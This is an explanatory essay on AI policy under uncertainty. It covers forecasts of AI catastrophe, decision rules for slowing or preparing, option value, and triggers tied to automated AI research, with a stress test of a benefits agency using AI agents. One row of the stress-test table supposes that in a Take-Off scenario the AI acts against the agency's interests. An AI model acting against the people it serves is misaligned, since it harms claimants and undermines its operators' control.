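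Some of the domestic policies would do less damage if AI progress stalled. A rule that lets companies use only nine-month-old AI for research would have very little effect if models hardly changed in that time, though it would matter a great deal if they improved dramatically. Resilience and defensive technology would still be useful. The AI Action Plan would do reasonably well if firms could use existing models better, but companies that had built data centres in expectation of much faster progress could lose a lot of money.

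If AI does keep improving, delay could cost lives. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of these deaths, having it ten years later would cost about 60 million lives. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. The delay would therefore be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than

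60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be 3.75 points. This calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would make preventing extinction more important. It also probably overstates the downside of Plan A, under which expert-level AI would be curing diseases from 2035. On the other side, Alexander argues that the longer people wait for advanced AI, the longer they remain exposed to nuclear war and other dangers that it might help prevent.

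Lifland's estimates give Plan A a 47-point advantage over racing, so anyone who accepts them would find the delay worthwhile. Someone who thinks the total risk is 2% would not, because no plan could lower that risk by 3.75 points.

### Whether slower progress would lower the risk

In the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how dangerous AI would be after slow and rapid progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI causes one.

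| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| **2030** | 0.08% | 1% |
| **2050** | 1% | 5% |
| **2100** | 2% | 10% |

The experts are far less worried than Plan A's designers. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe with Plan A at 15%, while the median expert puts it at 10% by 2100 after rapid progress. The experts do expect smaller disasters, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, most commonly through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Resilience policies are at least as relevant to those dangers as a treaty.

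It is tempting to use the table to calculate the benefit of slowing AI down. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and progress is otherwise slow. The risk of catastrophe by 2100 is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%.

If a policy cut the chance of rapid progress to 20%, the risk would apparently fall to

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

But this is right only if speed itself causes the whole difference between 10% and 2%. The survey's forecasts are conditional on how fast progress is, and the causal effect of slowing it may be different. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than other patients, but moving them to an ordinary ward wouldn't save them.

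Speed probably causes some of the difference. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. But powerful AI might also be easier to build than most people think. That would make rapid progress more likely and make it easier for a careless company or a terrorist to build something dangerous. A speed limit wouldn't change how easy the technology is to build.

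The experts may also have imagined that slow progress means technical obstacles. If a treaty holds AI back instead, the same powerful systems could arrive in 2035, leaving 65 years before 2100 for them to cause a catastrophe. How a government slows AI also matters, because sabotaging a rival's data centres could start a war.

To allow for this, let *x* be the risk, in percent, in futures where the policy has turned rapid progress into slow progress. These make up 20% of the total, so the overall risk is

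0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × *x* + 0.6 × 2% = 3.2% + 0.2*x*.

| Risk in the futures that the policy slows | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6% |
| 6% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 5.2% |
| 15% | 6.2% |

If people use the time gained from the slowdown well, *x* could be 2% or lower. If *x* is 10%, the policy achieves nothing, and if it is 15%, the policy makes matters worse.

A policy can also reduce risk without changing the speed of AI progress. If better defences halved the risk after rapid progress, from 10% to 5%, the overall risk would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.2%. That is lower than the 3.6% that would result from halving the chance of rapid progress, even on the most favourable reading of the survey.

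The Forecasting Research Institute could help by asking about particular policies, such as a US–China slowdown agreement. Forecasters would need to estimate the risk with and without the agreement, imagining the same world in 2029, with the same models and accidents, in both cases.

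## Choosing what to do when the path is uncertain

A government usually has to choose a policy before anyone can say how much that policy would change the risk. It can still choose sensibly because it only needs to know which option is better, and it can use any of several rules for ranking options when the future is uncertain.

In this invented example, a government has three options. It can wait and see how AI develops. It can prepare by hiring inspectors, strengthening hospital computer systems and drafting emergency laws. Or it can restrict AI now by capping the size of new models. The table gives the total loss from each option if AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid. The losses include slower growth and delayed medicines as well as damage from AI itself.

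| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| **Prepare** | 5 | 8 | 50 |
| **Restrict now** | 35 | 25 | 20 |

Restricting AI does worst on the slow path, where it holds back useful technology and prevents little harm. Preparing halves the loss on the rapid path, but even a well-prepared government would suffer a good deal.

### Three rules for the same table

One rule is to choose the lowest expected loss, which means multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results. With the economists' average probabilities from the survey by Karger and colleagues, rounded to 39%, 47% and 14%, the expected losses are

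Wait: 0.39 × 0 + 0.47 × 10 + 0.14 × 100 = 18.7

Prepare: 0.39 × 5 + 0.47 × 8 + 0.14 × 50 ≈ 12.7

Restrict now: 0.39 × 35 + 0.47 × 25 + 0.14 × 20 = 28.2

Preparing is best by this rule. But the rule needs probabilities, and people who study AI disagree about them.

Another rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option on the same path. On the rapid path, restricting is best, with a loss of 20, while waiting has a loss of 100, so the regret from waiting is 100 − 20 = 80.

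| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | 2 | 80 | **80** |
| **Prepare** | 5 | 0 | 30 | **30** |
| **Restrict now** | 35 | 17 | 0 | **35** |

Preparing wins again, narrowly. It would win under this rule even if rapid progress had a one-in-a-million chance, which is hard to defend. Adding an option nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose an official adds a total ban on AI, with losses of 90, 70 and 10. The ban has a worst regret of 90, so it loses. But it lowers the best possible loss on the rapid path from 20 to 10, which raises the worst regret of preparing to 40. Restricting stays at 35 and wins.

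A government could instead look for an option with acceptable results on every path. If it can tolerate a loss of up to 60, preparing and restricting both pass, but waiting fails. At a limit of 40, only restricting passes, and at 30, no option does. This rule suits decisions where one bad result would be ruinous, but much of the argument then becomes about where to set the limit.

### How wrong the forecast can be

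Preparing has the lowest expected loss for a wide range of forecasts. Let *p* be the probability of rapid progress, and keep the ratio of slow to moderate progress at 39 to 47. The expected losses are then approximately

Wait: 5.5(1 − *p*) + 100*p*

Prepare: 6.6(1 − *p*) + 50*p*

Restrict now: 29.5(1 − *p*) + 20*p*

Preparing is better than waiting when *p* is above about 2%, and better than restricting when *p* is below about 43%. The planner who put the probability of the rapid scenario between 10% and 35% could therefore choose to prepare without narrowing that range.

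Some forecasts fall outside that range. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German guide for decision-makers last updated in August 2026, gives a 5% chance that AI will plateau over 36 months, a 50% chance that it will continue at its recent pace and a 45% chance that it will accelerate. With those probabilities, restricting has the lowest expected loss, at 23.3, compared with 26.8 for preparing and 50 for waiting. But the institute's accelerated path is less extreme than the economists' rapid scenario, so a government that used the 45% figure would also have to reconsider the losses.

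### How values change the choice

People can agree on every probability and still choose differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

Suppose one person cares greatly about future generations and multiplies every loss on the rapid path by five. Another expects society to recover from most disasters and divides those losses by ten. Both accept the probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

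| Weight on rapid-path losses | Wait | Prepare | Restrict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-tenth** | **6.1** | 6.4 | 25.7 |
| **Original** | 18.7 | **12.7** | 28.2 |
| **Five times** | 74.7 | 40.7 | **39.4** |

Each option now has the lowest expected loss in one case. Preparing has the lowest when the weight is between about one-seventh and 4.7, so moderate differences in values don't change which option is best. Larger differences can change it, and better forecasts would not settle them. A minister who presents such a choice as purely technical is hiding a judgement about how much weight each harm deserves.

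### Paying to keep a choice open

A measure that achieves little today can still be worth taking if it allows a better choice later. Economists call this benefit "option value".

Suppose the government in the example could also set up an inspection team, at a cost of 1 on every path. If rapid progress began and the team noticed in time, the government could switch from preparing to restricting, which would cut its loss from 50 to 30. The net benefit is

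P(rapid) × P(team notices in time) × loss avoided − cost.

If the team always notices, this is 0.14 × 1 × 20 − 1 = 1.8, so the team is worth having. It would still probably look like a waste of money, because there is an 86% chance that rapid progress never comes and the team has nothing to do. Judging the team by its results in 2030 would be a mistake, like regretting fire insurance because the house didn't burn down.

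The benefit depends heavily on how often the team would notice rapid acceleration in time. If it would do so in only half of rapid futures, the net benefit falls to 0.4, and below about 36% the net benefit is negative. False alarms also reduce the benefit. If the team wrongly triggered restrictions in 5% of the other futures, at a loss of 20 each time, the expected loss would rise by 0.86 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.86, nearly half the net benefit of a team that never misses.

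### When to act on each kind of risk

Sarma and colleagues set out the argument that preparing too early is less harmful than preparing too late. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared early will have paid sooner than necessary for technical staff and testing equipment that are useful anyway.

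They also present the case against relying on this argument. Besides favouring large companies, early rules can make it harder to use AI for defence. These drawbacks are easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. If taken too far, the argument could justify almost any precaution, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Judging each measure by what it adds to those already in place helps to prevent this. In the example, a second inspection team watching for the same danger would cost another 1 but add almost nothing if the first team was reliable.

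Their advice is to match the timing of each policy to the evidence that matters for it.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| **Technical expertise, AI testing and international forums** | Now, because they are useful on every path |
| **Security and safety measures** | When AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if nobody has released the system |
| **Research funding, training and infrastructure** | Continuously, because stopping and restarting is expensive |
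| **Help for displaced workers** | When job losses or falling wages appear, using systems built beforehand |

Other policies make sense only if a particular forecast is right. Strict near-term safety requirements assume that powerful AI is coming soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state such assumptions openly and review them as evidence arrives.

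The advice on jobs is sensible if disruption takes years, but it could fail if AI automated a lot of office work at once. A government can reduce that danger by passing a law now that raises unemployment insurance payments if unemployment reaches a stated level. It would then spend little if change is gradual, and wouldn't have to design a new system during a crisis.

The appliedAI Institute has sorted a list of 33 measures in a similar way. It classes 20 as worth doing on any path, including a study of which jobs AI could affect. Another eight, such as preparing for AI-powered cyberattacks, are for futures in which AI progress continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The remaining five are only for accelerated progress and include emergency tax measures and ways to respond quickly to a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

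That last group shows a danger in sorting measures by the future in which they would be needed. A rapid-response mechanism is useful only on the fast path, but a government that waited until it was on that path might not have time to build one. The "no regret" label can also mislead, because the institute applies it to measures such as ambitious research on new AI architectures, which could cost a lot and produce nothing.

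### Triggers that have nearly fired

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observable events would lead governments to reconsider their assumptions. Their two examples are AI autonomously completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

AI is close to the software trigger on well-defined tasks. If the length of test tasks it can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, that length would rise from one working week to two in about March 2027 and to four by that summer. Anyone using this trigger should specify the success rate and the kind of project before the results arrive, because the test tasks are tidier than most real projects and METR's headline figures have been based on a success rate of only 50%.

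The research trigger is harder to judge, because "half of AI research" could mean half of the tasks, the working hours or the value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. That shows AI is doing a lot of the coding, but not whether research is progressing faster.

A rough estimate of the time AI saves researchers is possible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Computing power accounts for part of the progress, so AI must have made algorithmic progress more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. If researchers' labour and their experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must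 have become

2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

In Kwa's strict model of automation, an uplift of 2 means AI has automated half of researchers' work, and an uplift of 10 means it has automated 90%. By that measure, Anthropic passed the trigger some time ago.

The calculation involves several guesses, and its agreement with staff reports is weak support for them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample and question framing. AI still does badly on research tasks that need judgement. It has probably automated the tasks that used to fill more than half of Anthropic researchers' working hours, but nobody outside the company can show that it has automated half of the value of their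 work.

### Who can see the evidence

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own trigger. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the trigger is a doubling in the pace of progress, to which automated research must plausibly have contributed a substantial part. Anthropic made its decision based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not reach the trigger by itself.

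Acting on expectations is reasonable because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic has admitted that it once recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. As Zinner notes, the company hasn't specified which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

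Even with inside access, it can be difficult to tell whether a company has crossed such a line. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the testers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate in METR's wider assessment ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. With that much uncertainty, it makes little sense to respond very differently to estimates of 1.9 and 2.1.

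People who can only use public models know even less. Mowshowitz argues that they could conclude that ability jumped once and then progress returned to its old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Independent testers can watch for the software trigger in released models, and statistical agencies can watch for job losses. But governments depend on what companies report or let inspectors see to track the speed of AI research.

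Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to monitor the automation of research in a standard format. They acknowledge that a company might not want to report first, because doing so could attract regulation or help its competitors. A law requiring the same confidential report from every company would remove much of that disadvantage.

They also warn against trip wires that automatically set off a response, because it is hard to say in advance what crossing a threshold will mean. That is a good reason for a trigger to start a review rather than something like a ban. But officials can ignore a review, as they have ignored many earlier milestones in AI. A deadline would make the review stronger. For example, the law could require the responsible minister to publish a decision within 30 days, and impose temporary reporting duties on companies if the minister missed the deadline.

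### Testing a policy against several futures

The UK government encourages its departments to work out what each of its five AI scenarios would mean for their own area, so they can find out where a policy would fail and how to adapt it. This is close to the rule of seeking acceptable results on every path.

A benefits agency might plan to replace half of its case workers with AI agents by 2029, under a seven-year contract with one American supplier. It would first decide what results are acceptable, such as paying 95% of valid claims within two weeks even in a bad month, and then go through the scenarios.

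| Scenario | What could go wrong | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | AI handles simple claims, but disputed ones pile up | Keep more experienced staff |
| **Open Frontier** | Hackers disrupt the service for weeks | Build a separate backup payment system |
| **Augmented Growth** | The AI fails, and staff have forgotten how to assess claims | Have staff assess some claims without AI |
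| **Transformation Economy** | Claims surge, and the supplier raises its prices | Agree prices for extra claims in advance |
| **Take-Off** | The US government limits access to the best models, or the AI acts against the agency's interests | Prepare to make essential payments without AI agents |

Several changes help in more than one future. Experienced staff could handle disputed claims in Slow Burn and keep payments going in Take-Off. The agency might replace only 30% of its case workers and include a right to leave the contract after two years. It would then repeat the test, because the new plan saves less money and might miss its budget in a future where the original plan would have worked well.

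The agency should add important futures that the five scenarios leave out, such as one in which companies withhold their best models from all customers. It should also test sudden shocks, such as losing a model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Staff could practise by switching off the AI agents for a day and measuring how many claims they can still pay.

A stress test can't show which future is most likely, so it can't justify unlimited spending on every weakness. If the backup payment system costs £50 million, the agency still has to estimate how likely a long outage is and how many people it would leave without money.

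### Three common mistakes

Planners often prepare only for the median forecast. In the invented example, the median lies on the moderate path, where waiting has a loss of 10 and preparing has a loss of 8. Waiting is worse than preparing by 50 on the rapid path, but a minister who considers only the median might reasonably wait, because the difference there is only 2.

Governments can also make the mistake of choosing a trigger that nobody measures. A law that takes effect when AI has "automated half of AI research" would lead to a long legal dispute unless it specified the unit of measurement, the evidence required and who decides. Even a trigger that somebody measures can stop being useful. As Cotra noted in March, the estimate of the best model's time horizon had become so imprecise that nobody could have known whether the model had passed a 24-hour threshold. AI can also reach a threshold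 sooner than planners expect. The appliedAI Institute still cites a projection that AI will complete two-week tasks by 2029, about two years later than the latest trend implies.

The most serious mistake is to set a trigger at the level of danger instead of well before it. If a response takes *L* months to start and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then

trigger level = level of danger ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*).

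Suppose a government wants safety rules in force by the time AI can complete projects that take people four weeks, or 160 working hours. The rules will take 18 months to start, like most measures in the SAFE AI Act. At the latest pace, the length of project AI can complete will double five times in those 18 months, so the government has to act when AI can complete 5-hour projects (160 ÷ 32). If the length doubles every seven months instead, the government could wait until AI can complete projects of about 27 hours. A government that checked only once a year would need to set an even lower threshold, because on the faster trend the length would grow about tenfold between checks.

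The best AI models reached a time horizon of about five hours at the end of 2025. A government that had acted then would have its rules in force in the summer of 2027, about when models would reach four-week projects if the current trend continues.
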